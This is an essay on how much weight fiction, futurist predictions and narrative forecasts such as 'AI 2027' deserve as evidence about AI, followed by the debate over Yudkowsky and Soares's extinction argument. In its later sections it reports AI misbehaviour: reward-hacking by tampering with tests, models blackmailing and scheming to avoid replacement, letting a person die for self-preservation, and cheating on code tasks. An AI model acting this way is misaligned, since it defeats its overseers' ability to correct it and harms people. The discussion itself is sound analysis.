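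A fair test of his predictions has to count the mistaken one about floating cars as well as the correct ones about Mars ships and telephones. Quoting only the correct ones would make him look more reliable than he was. This matters because if he and writers like him could foresee technology, a novel or film about AI by one of them would deserve some weight as evidence.

### Counting only the hits

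The Marginalian's *Why Science-Fiction Writers Are So Good at Predicting the Future* (2014) credits science-fiction writers with a "formidable track record" and supports this with a list of predictions. According to the list, Arthur C. Clarke foresaw the iPad in 1968, Isaac Asimov foresaw online education, and Douglas Adams foresaw ebooks. The list also includes Ray Bradbury's prediction that we would reach Mars, although so far only robots have. The article lists no failures, so it can't be used to work out how often the writers were right.

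A list of writers' correct predictions would exist even if no writer had any foresight. Suppose a thousand writers make ten predictions each, and every prediction has a 10% chance of coming true by luck (these figures are invented). About 1,000 of the 10,000 predictions will come true. One or two of the writers will get at least five out of ten right, and they may well become famous for it.

Correctly predicting a surprising event can even be a sign of a poor forecaster. Jerker Denrell, who studies how people make decisions, examined experts' forecasts of interest rates and inflation. He told Harvard Business Review, in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, that the analyst who correctly predicted the largest number of unusual events, six, had the worst overall accuracy. His forecasts were off by 41.5%, against an average of 17.4% for the other experts. Denrell thinks the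 traits that lead people to depart from the consensus usually lead them to be wrong as well.

The remedy is to settle the list of predictions, and how each will be judged, before checking any of them. Ideally, someone other than the forecaster chooses the texts, extracts every claim about the future, and writes down what would have to happen, and by when, for each claim to count as right.

The scoring rule must also be set in advance. The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following year's edition grades them. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, the report counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The score is 48% if only full hits count, 57% if a partial hit earns half a point, and 59% if partial hits are excluded from the total. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026), which grades a well-known essay predicting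 human-level AI by 2027, also states what evidence would reverse each of its verdicts.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thought AI could make this the most important century in history. People often replied that nobody can predict so far ahead. Karnofsky tested this objection in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), for which he needed forecasters who had not become famous by being right. He vaguely remembered the phrase "Big Three" of science fiction, searched for it, and took the names that came up, which were Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Hindsight may still have biased the selection, because writers whose imagined futures soon looked ridiculous may have been less likely to join the Big Three.

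He commissioned the firm Arb Research to score the predictions. Arb gathered 475 files of the three men's books, essays and interviews, about a third of their nonfiction, and searched them for predictions related to technology. Arb and its contractors marked each prediction as right, wrong, or ambiguous (which included near misses). They also rated its difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prescient claim made without a trend to extrapolate from. Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions.

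Karnofsky's figures cover predictions made at least 30 years ahead. His hit rates exclude ambiguous cases, while the fifth column below counts them as misses.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Hit rate, ambiguous as misses | Karnofsky's hit rate | Karnofsky's hit rate, difficult predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 35% | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 40% | 47% | 58% |
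| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 28% | 32% | 6% |

Karnofsky found Asimov quite impressive as a predictor, Clarke fairly solid and Heinlein unserious. Heinlein predicted in one place that medicine would conquer the common cold and in another that we would probably still be looking for a cure, so one of the two predictions was bound to be correct. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, judged the three writers' record not great but not terrible.

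A hit rate of 44% is hard to judge without a base rate. Suppose claims as specific as Asimov's come true 20% of the time whether or not he makes them. His endorsement would then raise the odds from 1:4 to about 4:5, a likelihood ratio of roughly 3, which is as strong as the safety test in the earlier example. But if such claims come true 44% of the time anyway, the ratio is 1 and his endorsement provides no evidence. Karnofsky acknowledges there is no clear benchmark, so he reads the predictions and judges how obvious they were.

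The grades also depend on the grader. Heinlein predicted that a giant electronic brain would control all aircraft across a continent. Arb marked this prediction as right, but agreed to call it ambiguous after a reader objected. In *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model extract and score the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles. Ten of them matched predictions in Arb's set, and the model gave seven of those the same score as Arb had.

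Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein were all better at predicting what technology would be able to do than how it would interact with the economy or culture. Asimov got 11 right and 4 wrong on pure technology (73%), but 12 right and 25 wrong on everything else (32%). The corresponding rates were 51% and 40% for Clarke, and 41% and 19% for Heinlein. A writer who correctly predicts thinking machines may therefore be much less reliable about what will happen once people have them.

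### Dan Luu's harsher verdict

The programmer Dan Luu reviewed a different group, the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and found that all of them had poor records. Among those who made enough checkable predictions to score, Patrick Dixon did best, getting 10% of his predictions right. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% right. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has claimed to be right 86% of the time. But when Luu checked a list of predictions that one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited to support this claim, he counted 4 right out of 59, or 7%.

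Luu grades more strictly than Arb. He reads each prediction literally, treats a near miss as a miss, and throws out any claim that something "may" happen, since nothing could prove it false. Arb scored some such claims as right. Luu also thinks Karnofsky overstated the accuracy rate by dropping the near misses.

But stricter grading does not explain the whole gap, because Luu accepts that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein would still do much better under it than his futurists. He blames the futurists' habit of applying one big idea, often exponential growth, to subjects they understood only superficially. The accurate predictors he found, including Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, knew their fields in depth. He admits that picking these people from memory could bias the comparison. If he is right about expertise, a screenwriter with a passing interest in computers is unlikely to predict AI well.

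Karnofsky argues that present forecasts about AI should be better than the Big Three's casual remarks because people have put far more work into them. Luu replies that such work can be superficial. He criticises a long report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy on when AI might transform the world, because its answer depends heavily on a guess about how fast computing will get cheaper. He does not think that attaching probabilities to a guess improves it.

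Cotra's guess has held up better than Luu's criticism suggested. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, who found Cotra pretty close on the price of computing. Her large error was expecting better algorithms to bring gains of 30% a year, when the actual figure was 200%.

### Forecasts are not plots

Arb did not use any fiction, so its results measure how accurate the three writers were when they were trying to be right. They had other aims when writing stories. In Asimov's *I, Robot*, a little girl has a robot nursemaid in the 1990s. His 1964 forecast that robots in 2014 would be neither common nor very good was much closer to the truth.

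Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots "positronic" brains because he had recently learned about the positron, the antimatter counterpart of the electron. According to *Asimov on science fiction*, a summary of one of his essays, he knew that the two particles destroy each other on contact, so such a brain would quickly burn out, but he considered this beside the point. He also wrote a story in which nobody ever reaches the summit of Everest. According to Big Issue, the story appeared seven months after Hillary and Tenzing had climbed the mountain, and Asimov denied that he could predict the future.

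Other novelists say the same about themselves. According to Scientific American's *What a Science Fiction Writer Knows about Predicting the Future*, when someone at the British Library asked Iain Banks in 2012 what might be coming, he replied that it was a common mistake to imagine that "a science-fiction writer knows something about the future".

Storytellers' predictions do sometimes come close. In *The World Set Free* (1914), H.G. Wells described aircraft dropping "atomic bombs", three decades before Hiroshima. But Wells had been reading the chemist Frederick Soddy, who had already written about the energy stored in radium. A University of Warwick page similarly attributes science fiction's apparent prediction of smartphones to the logical extension of known trends and physical principles. In such cases the evidence came from the science, and readers of the novel got it second-hand, mixed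 with whatever the plot required.

Reactor's *Why Science Fiction Can't Predict the Future* argues that people who call Orwell prescient are really praising his skill with metaphor. A proper test of whether plots predict the future would list the futures in a random sample of novels before checking whether any of them came true. Arb's study is not a substitute for that test.

### *What 2026 Looks Like*

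Some storytellers do try to be right. They write *narrative forecasts*, which are dated stories about the future that they offer as predictions and that other people can score. (The extinction story in Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is different, as they use it to illustrate an argument.)

The best-known writer of such forecasts is Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*. He wrote the most plausible version of 2022 that he could, then continued the story year by year to 2026.

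Kokotajlo reviewed his predictions with Clara Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He foresaw the excitement of 2023, training runs costing over $100 million, and American limits on China's access to chips, though he expected the limits in 2024 and they came in 2022. For 2025, he described developers losing interest in ever-larger models and instead having models work for longer in "bureaucracies", which resemble today's teams of AI agents. Kokotajlo says that he made these predictions by asking what the obvious next step was and by extrapolating the growth of models, and that he was lucky with the exact years.

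He was wrong about politics. He expected a flood of AI propaganda and, by 2026, an internet so divided that American liberals and conservatives would use entirely separate technology. He also thought the chip shortage would ease in 2024 and that developers would train agents on games such as Diplomacy. Developers instead used problems in mathematics, programming and web research.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) breaks the essay's first three years into 35 predictions. Its yearly figures add up to 19 totally correct, 9 partly correct or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. The share that were totally correct fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. These grades are rough, because one person assigned them in about an hour, mostly by intuition. Still, this is a very good record for such a detailed account of a fast-moving field.

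People remember Kokotajlo's old essay as even more accurate than it was. "He got it all right", Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, before conceding in the next paragraph that this was not literally true and listing exceptions. Alexander was announcing a new forecast he had written with Kokotajlo and others, and he promoted it mainly by pointing to the old essay.

### *AI 2027*

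The new forecast, *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025. In it, AI companies fully automate their own programming in 2027. The resulting systems speed up research, and by the end of the year they are superintelligent and able to take control from humanity.

Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own story's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The group estimated how fast each quantity was moving compared with the story, with a score of 0.5 meaning half as fast. Overall, reality was moving at about 65% of the story's pace. The group judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, but some of those had been easy. For example, it says its account of how companies train models was already true when the story was published.

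The results behind the 65% vary widely. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on a standard programming test would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue, however, came to about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion forecast. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the authors averaged over categories to keep these from dominating. A plain average of the 15 gives 75%, and to their credit, the authors headlined the less flattering figure.

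*AI 2027* came with a graph forecasting growth in METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. The graph contained an error, which makes the result hard to interpret. Actual progress is 0.66 times as fast as the published curve and 1.04 times as fast as the curve that the forecast's underlying model implied. The second comparison is a fair test of the model, but the graph gave readers a forecast that was too fast.

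Forecasters who told no story made similar errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of predictions for the year. According to AI Futures Project, the respondents expected a score of 88% on the same programming test by December, but the actual score was 81%, and they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. On this evidence, the story did not make its authors' predictions noticeably worse, and there is no sign that it made them better.

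Forecasters who grade their own predictions may be too lenient. In *AI 2027* the leading company keeps its best model to itself for some time, but a reader pointed out that the public now gets new models soon after the companies do. AI Futures Project agreed and admitted it had forgotten to mention this. Other changes have favoured the forecast. In a discussion of an outside review at Second Thoughts, one of the authors said that revenue had since moved further ahead of the story and that the leading company's valuation, which had been behind, was roughly where the story put it.

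The plot depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, which is the most important quantity and the hardest to measure. The authors judge that the speed-up is well behind the story's pace, mainly because they now think they overestimated it at the start. They had little good data. The most important part of the story is whether a superintelligent system would turn on people, and a correct forecast of revenue or chips is almost no evidence about that.

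### Dates, quantities and the whole story

*Terminator 2* also gives a date, 29 August 1997, for Skynet becoming self-aware. When that day passed quietly, nobody thought less of the film, because nobody had relied on it as a forecast. Kokotajlo and his colleagues did have to revise *AI 2027*, because its dates and quantities made it possible to tell whether it was wrong and by how much. If progress ran at 65% of the pace they had originally forecast, the rapid advance to superintelligence that they had set in 2027 would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. They also expected computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly, which moved the advance to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

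A plot follows a single line of events, so the authors had to state their uncertainty outside the story. Alexander's announcement was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and the authors published separate estimates of when each development might come.

Dates and numbers do not solve the problem of conjunction, and Kokotajlo accepts that a complete story is far less likely to be true than a few specific claims. *What 2026 Looks Like* was false as a whole as soon as one of its predictions failed, but it was still worth reading because most of the others held up at least in part. Each claim in a narrative forecast therefore has to be graded, and believed or doubted, separately.

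He defends the format on other grounds. He told Collier that writing out a future in detail can expose plot holes in a scenario that seemed plausible, or show that every step of one that seemed crazy makes perfect sense. Finding a hole is a good reason to lower an estimate of the scenario's probability. But the analysts who thought a break in diplomatic relations was more likely when it was paired with an invasion of Poland also had a story in which each step made sense. A writer who finds no holes should therefore be slow to raise the estimate.

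## Stories as arguments

A story may be worth citing for its reasoning even if its author had no foresight about AI. Several of the first scientists to write about intelligent machines cited fiction, mostly for its arguments.

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in a 1951 BBC radio talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

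The narrator of Butler's 1872 satire *Erewhon* visits a country that has destroyed its machines, and three chapters reproduce the treatise that persuaded people to do it. The treatise argues that machines are evolving much faster than animals ever did and will become our masters, though no machine in the story takes control of anybody. Butler had already made this case, without a story, in an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper. Two years later he wrote to the same paper treating machines as extensions of the human body rather than rivals to it. Turing was therefore citing an argument that happened to be in a novel, and Butler's authority could not settle whether it was right, because he had argued both ways.

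Turing may have been partly teasing. *Irony with a Point*, a study of the talk, stresses that he was discussing how people would feel about such machines, and that he had in mind intellectuals who feared losing their jobs.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), the statistician I.J. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine better than people at every such task would design better machines than they could. Those machines would design better ones still, in what he called an intelligence explosion. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good found it curious that hardly anyone made this point outside science fiction, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

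He then mentioned a story about a machine that refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. The story is an objection to his conclusion, so he was evidently using science fiction as a source of arguments rather than counting how many authors agreed with him.

### Wiener's literal-minded machines

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. People often told him that a machine could produce nothing its makers had not put into it, so its makers would always be able to control it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) answered with the example of a real draughts program that learned from its past games and could beat the man who had written it after 10 to 20 hours.

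He turned to fables to explain why this might be dangerous. In Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a boy enchants a broom to fetch water, cannot remember the spell that stops it, and nearly drowns. In W.W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, a father uses a magic paw to wish for £200. A man from the factory where his son works then comes to tell the family that the machinery has killed the son and that the company is offering them £200.

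Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc* (1964), traced the danger in such tales to the literal-mindedness of magic, which grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". He expected machines that learn to be literal-minded in the same way. His argument has roughly these premises:

1. A machine pursues the goal that people give it and attaches no weight to anything else.
2. When people state a goal, they leave out many things they care about.
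3. Pursuing the stated goal hard enough will often damage some of those things.
4. If the machine works too fast for people to follow, they may not find out in time to stop it.

So a fast, powerful machine with a carelessly stated goal may do great harm before anyone can intervene. Wiener does not state the premise about damage separately, but the argument fails without it.

Wiener could have left out the broom and the monkey's paw, because neither is a premise of his argument. He made the same point with two examples that involve no magic. In the first, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum production. He may go bankrupt with a warehouse full of bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. In the second, a machine has learned strategy from war games. If the rules for winning left out national survival, the machine might choose a policy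 that won on points and destroyed the country.

The bottle factory also illustrates Wiener's argument better than the paw does. In Jacobs's story, the wishes go wrong on purpose, because a holy man enchanted the paw to show that it is folly to defy fate. A machine that merely took the wish for £200 literally could get the money in many ways, and hardly any of them involve a death. But a factory that must make as many bottles as possible has never made enough, and every extra bottle uses up money and glass that the owner wanted for something else. Someone who learned Wiener's argument from *The Monkey's Paw* might conclude that machines will be spiteful or that every small request is deadly, though Wiener believed neither.

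Wiener thought people usually get what they want by checking their progress and turning back if something is wrong, so the greatest risk comes from a process that nobody can inspect until it has finished. He said he would hate to ride in the first trial of a self-steering car unless it had a handle he could use to take over. Safety devices did not reassure him much, because engineers can only design them for dangers they have already recognised.

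Whether real machines are literal-minded is a factual question, and today's language models have turned out to be less so than he expected. They learn from a great deal of human writing, and a model asked to help raise £200 will usually not treat a relative's death as an acceptable way to get it. His premise has held up better for the scores developers use in training. If developers reward a model whenever its program passes a set of tests, it may learn to tamper with the tests, because the score did not measure what they wanted.

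### Arguments in disguise

A *thought experiment* is an imagined case that someone uses to test a principle or to show what follows from stated assumptions. The standard example is Galileo's argument against Aristotle's claim that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones. Galileo imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. If Aristotle was right, the light stone should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. Galileo found this contradiction without doing a physical experiment.

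The *Introduction* (2014) to a journal issue on thought experiments quotes the historian Thomas Kuhn, who called them "an occasionally potent tool" for understanding nature. It is puzzling that they work at all, since nobody observes anything new while imagining a scenario.

The philosopher of science John Norton argues in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism* that thought experiments are ordinary arguments presented as pictures or stories. Thinking can only transform what we already know, so any knowledge of the world in the conclusion must have come from the premises. Those premises may be explicit, such as a law of physics, or so familiar that nobody states them. The conclusion deserves exactly as much belief as the argument, once written out, can justify. Replacing a thought experiment with its argument would therefore prove just as much, though the argument might be harder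 to follow.

Norton supports this by reconstructing many thought experiments as arguments, and he says that a single one that resisted the treatment would refute him. He also points out that thought experiments can contradict each other. In one of his examples, a helicopter rotor pushes a mass *m* of air downwards every second at speed *v*, which gives a lift of *mv*. Doubling its radius makes it sweep four times the area. If it also turns half as fast, the air moves at *v*/2 and the rotor shifts 2*m* of it per second, so the lift is

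2*m* × *v*/2 = *mv*

which is the same as before. Repeating this for ever seems to lead to an infinitely large rotor that stands still and produces lift. But an ordinary rotor standing still produces no lift, and doubling its size makes no difference, so an infinitely large one should produce none either.

At least one of these stories must contain a false premise or a bad inference. The suspicious step is the assumption that whatever holds after each doubling also holds after infinitely many. The stories are equally vivid and easy to follow, so we can choose between them only by examining their arguments.

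Brown disputes Norton's account in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, holding that some thought experiments, including Galileo's, give us knowledge of nature that does not come from observation. *Norton and the Logic of Thought Experiments* (2016) objects that, by Norton's own standards, a good logical form never justifies a thought experiment in any deep sense. Even if Brown is right about the laws of motion, a trained AI's behavior depends on its data and the details of its training, and it is hard to see how anyone could learn those by imagination alone.

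Novels are much longer and more detailed than Galileo's example, but the philosopher Catherine Elgin argued in 2014 that works of fiction can also function as thought experiments. An experimenter sets up artificial conditions to reveal a feature of the world that is normally obscured, and a novelist can do the same with characters and events. *The Epistemic Value of Speculative Fiction* (2015) makes the related argument that long, moving works of science fiction and fantasy, with details that seem irrelevant, let readers appraise the consequences of an idea better than a philosopher's brief example does.

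Gregory Currie was more cautious in *Imagining and Knowing* (2020). He accepts that people sometimes learn from fiction, but he thinks enthusiasts exaggerate how often, overrate authors' insight into human nature, and neglect the errors that fiction spreads. He also thinks that people who claim we learn from fiction should provide serious evidence. Dohrn (2016), in *Fiction and thought experiment*, presents a dilemma. If fiction contributes nothing unique, other ways of thinking could replace it, but if it does, nothing guarantees that its contribution will meet the standards of science or philosophy, or even be coherent.

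For predictions about AI, Currie and Dohrn have the stronger argument. The details that Elgin and the 2015 paper praise may help a reader understand what life under a powerful AI would be like. But extra detail led professional analysts to judge a diplomatic crisis more likely when they should have judged it less likely, so a novel can improve a reader's understanding of an outcome even as it worsens their estimate of its probability.

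### Possible, worth testing, or likely

How much a story can support an argument depends on the conclusion. If someone claims that a machine could never escape its makers' control, one coherent story in which it does is a fair reply, as long as the story breaks no known law of nature. But authors can hide an impossibility behind a confident-sounding term, as Asimov did with his positronic brains.

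A story can also supply a hypothesis. *Thought Experiments, Hypotheses, and Cognitive Dimension of Literary Fiction* argues that hypotheses are valuable in themselves, in response to the complaint that literature can offer at best hypotheses and never knowledge. HAL's resistance to being disconnected suggests a hypothesis that researchers can test, and in recent tests some models used blackmail to try to avoid being replaced. The evidence in that case comes from the tests, and the film at most gave someone the idea for them.

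To show that an outcome is probable, an argument needs to show that it is likely compared with the alternatives. No single story can do this, but people easily mistake a possible outcome for a probable one. They ask how an AI could defeat humanity, hear a plausible account, and come away thinking that it probably would.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised people for generalising from fictional evidence. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he and the institute's president, Nate Soares, published in September 2025, contains a lot of fiction. One of its three parts is a story about an AI called Sable, and most of the other chapters open with a parable.

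The stories rest on Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that training does not give developers control over what an AI ends up wanting. Their main analogy is with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who had more surviving offspring, yet it produced people who like ice cream, which would have been hard to predict. In the same way, they argue, training will give an AI preferences that nobody chose and that are "vanishingly unlikely" to match our own. They conclude that an AI with such preferences and far more power than humanity would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Developers can test their ideas on AIs too weak to do much harm, they add, but the ideas have to work the first time on an AI that nobody can stop.

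This is close to Wiener's argument, but Wiener worried that a machine would pursue exactly the goal people gave it. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that it would pursue a different goal, so even a perfectly stated one would not make it safe.

A reader could skip the story of Sable and still have the book's whole argument, so Yudkowsky has not broken his own rule. The story answers people who cannot imagine how a computer program could kill anyone. It describes one conceivable way this could happen, without showing that it is likely.

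### "More theology than science"

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2025) argue that the book uses parables where it should have evidence. The chapter with the main argument contains about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 about an imaginary AI called Mink, and they found effectively no research on real models in it. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, in the magazine Reason, makes the same complaint, calling the book's case a "daisy chain of thought experiments". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have a stake in the question. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work, and they begin by noting that critics tell them this work will destroy the world. Their argument still deserves an answer on its merits.

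Barnett and colleagues want a theory that has evidence behind it and makes falsifiable predictions about weaker systems. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. They argue that millions of people use AIs every day in situations that never came up in training, and hardly ever catch one plotting to kill everybody. They wrote this eight months before the break-in at Hugging Face. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the book that friendly behaviour reveals little, because developers trained the models to be friendly and many different motives could produce that behaviour. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting, without specific evidence, that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee today's language models, and have always judged new evidence compatible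 with their theory after the fact.

They also reject the analogy between training and evolution. Natural selection can only act on the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. Training acts directly on every number in the model. They think training is more like a child's upbringing, and a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

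They also don't accept that there will be only one try. Engineers made cars and aircraft safer by finding and fixing faults as people used them, and OpenAI made its models much more obedient in the same way between GPT-1 and GPT-5. AIs will pass through a wide range between harmless and unstoppable, which will give people time to correct them. Microsoft, for example, falls within that range, because it would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world.

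Finally, they argue that the book's method is closer to theology than to science. They say Yudkowsky and Soares theorise about ideal, enormously powerful beings that do not exist, rely on long chains of abstract reasoning and ambiguous allegories, and offer a choice between salvation and extinction, with no room for muddling through. They would not call belief in a flat Earth theological, even though it is wrong, because it at least starts from observation.

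### The evidence the book does have

Yudkowsky and Soares do cite real systems, mostly in an online appendix. Barnett and colleagues quote six lines of evidence from it:

- Claude Opus 4, a model from Anthropic, blackmailed, schemed, wrote self-spreading programs and left messages for itself.
- Several models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves, in a scenario that Anthropic had invented.
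- Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another Anthropic model, regularly cheated on programming tasks.
- Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT began to flatter its users excessively after an update.
- Language models drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the listed behaviour is what their theory of alien drives predicts, and the opposite of what one would expect if it were easy to make AIs nice. Barnett and colleagues answer that every item on the list is human, since Hitler was a real person and people also cheat and flatter. They think the list fits a theory of human drives better, and that such behaviour is rare.

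Each side compares the alien theory with a different rival. As an invented example, suppose a model is 60% likely to cheat on programming tasks if training gives it alien motives, 60% likely if it picks up human ones, and 20% likely if niceness is easy to train. Someone who gives each theory a one-third probability and then sees a model cheat should raise the first two to about 43% each and lower the third to about 14%. The cheating is good evidence against the theory that niceness is easy to train, but it does not favour alien motives over human ones.

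That matters less than it might seem, because human motives can be dangerous too. A reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that a single superintelligent person would also be a serious risk, because that person would have preferences others do not share. But human motives also include affection and conscience, and if AIs acquire those too, extinction is much less certain than the book's title claims.

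Yudkowsky and Soares reason correctly about friendly behaviour. If training makes a model act friendly whatever its motives, its friendliness is little evidence of what those motives are (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). Misbehaviour that survives the same training is more informative, because the training discouraged it. The comparison with a colleague's cookies is poor, because we trust the colleague based on a long record of people sharing food at work and almost never poisoning anyone. We have no such record for AIs more powerful than their makers. But Barnett and colleagues are right that if no behaviour of current models could count against the theory, none can count in its favour.

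These six cases also cannot have persuaded Yudkowsky, because none of the models on the list existed when he announced in April 2022 that his institute's new strategy was "death with dignity", since humanity was obviously not going to solve the problem. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes the announcement as ostensibly an April Fool's joke. His confidence came from the theoretical argument, which has to be judged as a theoretical argument.

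### Arguing ahead of the evidence

Another reader on the Forum replied that many arguments about AI have to be logical rather than empirical. Dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, so it makes no sense to dismiss an argument about future systems because nobody has seen that behaviour yet. If a person can think of a way for a model to deceive its trainers, a future model might find it too.

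Wiener had seen the same difficulty with nuclear war. He noted that nobody could teach a machine to fight one from experience, because humanity would probably be extinct before there was enough of it. It would be foolish to wait for an example of extinction before taking the possibility seriously.

But people could reason about nuclear war because they had tested its components, and knew what one bomb did to a city and roughly how many bombs there were. A valid argument guarantees a true conclusion only if its premises are true, so someone arguing about an event before it happens still needs evidence for the premises. The reader's example of a deceptive model shows that deception is possible, but how likely it is depends on what training produces.

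Some of the book's premises need little new data. We know from ordinary experience with contracts and laws that people leave out things they care about when they state a goal. An AI far more powerful than humanity would also, almost by definition, win a conflict with it, though this doesn't establish how capable a real system would have to be to win.

The claim that training gives AIs preferences nobody intended needs data, which researchers can collect from existing models. The cheating and the flattery support a modest version of the claim, that training goes wrong in ways developers did not expect. They do not show that preferences good for us are "vanishingly unlikely". This stronger claim rests largely on the idea that most possible preferences would be bad for us. But most possible strings of letters are gibberish, and language models still write good English, because training does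 not pick outcomes at random. To conclude that a particular AI's preferences would almost certainly be bad for us, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to show that training selects for friendly behaviour without selecting for friendly motives. The evolution analogy suggests how that might happen, but not how often.

The hardest premise concerns the step from weak systems to strong ones, and the two sides offer contradictory thought experiments about it, like Norton's rotors. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine people who try to enslave young dragons. They argue that it makes little difference how fast the dragons grow up, because once mature they will act together to kill their owners. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would help. They then offer another imaginary case, in which people use genetic engineering to make each generation cleverer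 than the last. The final generation could easily defeat everybody else, but there would have been many earlier chances to notice and correct problems.

The disagreement over dragons and engineered humans is about whether an AI's behaviour while people can still correct it is a good guide to its behaviour afterwards. Developers can test part of this with each new generation of models by using the weaker models to predict how the stronger ones will behave, then checking. The dragons will look like the better comparison if the predictions keep failing as models get better at avoiding correction, while continued success will favour Barnett and colleagues. Even then, applying the results to a system that nobody can stop will be an extrapolation.

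## Scripture as testimony about the future

Anyone can check Wiener's argument about literal-minded machines without trusting Wiener, but the value of testimony depends on the person giving it. When a guard tells a passenger that the last train leaves at 11:40, his word is her reason for believing it, and it is a good reason only if he is honest and knows the timetable.

Many believers treat prophecy as testimony from God. People do not make that claim for fiction or forecasts, so the mixed record of novelists and futurists does not settle whether Revelation is evidence.

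Pointing out how little ancient authors knew doesn't help either. In The Daily Dot's *Artificial intelligence will make religion obsolete within our lifetime*, the philosopher John Messerly argues that these authors knew nothing of modern science and so could not have predicted superhuman machines. A believer can agree that John, the author of Revelation, had never heard of a computer and still claim that God knew about them.

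### Hume's test for witnesses

In *Of Miracles* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume proposed a test for testimony about extraordinary events. He argued that we trust witnesses because we have usually found their reports to be true. When a witness reports something very unusual, our experience of witnesses conflicts with our experience of how the world works. A miracle breaks a law of nature, so the experience against it is as strong as experience can be. Testimony should therefore convince us of a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for it to be false.

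Suppose a marvel has a one in a million chance of happening, and a witness would report it 99% of the time if it happened and one time in 10,000 if it didn't. In a million such cases, we would expect about one true report and 100 false ones. After hearing the witness, we should therefore put the probability of the marvel at about 1%, even though the report is 9,900 times more likely if the marvel happened than if it didn't. For the probability to reach 50%, the witness's false reports would have to be about as rare as the marvel.

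A second, equally reliable and independent witness would raise the probability to about 99%. So the rule allows belief in some extraordinary events, and Hume accepts this. He imagines that writers in all languages agree that the whole earth was dark for eight days from 1 January 1600, and he thinks philosophers ought to believe them. But if every historian of England reported that Elizabeth I had died, spent a month in her grave and then ruled for three more years, he would suspect a trick, because dishonesty and folly are so common.

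Hume is harsher about religion. If someone used a miracle to support a new faith, he would reject the report without examining it, because people have believed so many false stories of that kind. His own rule doesn't justify this, since a bad record is a reason to give the next report less weight, but not to refuse to examine it. Critics also object that he can call human experience of nature "uniform" only by assuming that every past report of a miracle was false.

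Hume extends the test to prophecy because he thinks only a miracle could let a person foretell the future. For Revelation 13, the miracle would be John's knowledge. The event he foretold need not be miraculous, since a machine that kills people breaks no law of nature. The test therefore makes it harder to show that John knew about AI, but it gives no reason to think that AI is safe.

John is also a single witness. Readers who connect Revelation 13 with AI often cite the book of Daniel in support, but John evidently knew that book, since his first beast combines the leopard, bear and lion of Daniel's vision. The two therefore do not count as independent witnesses.

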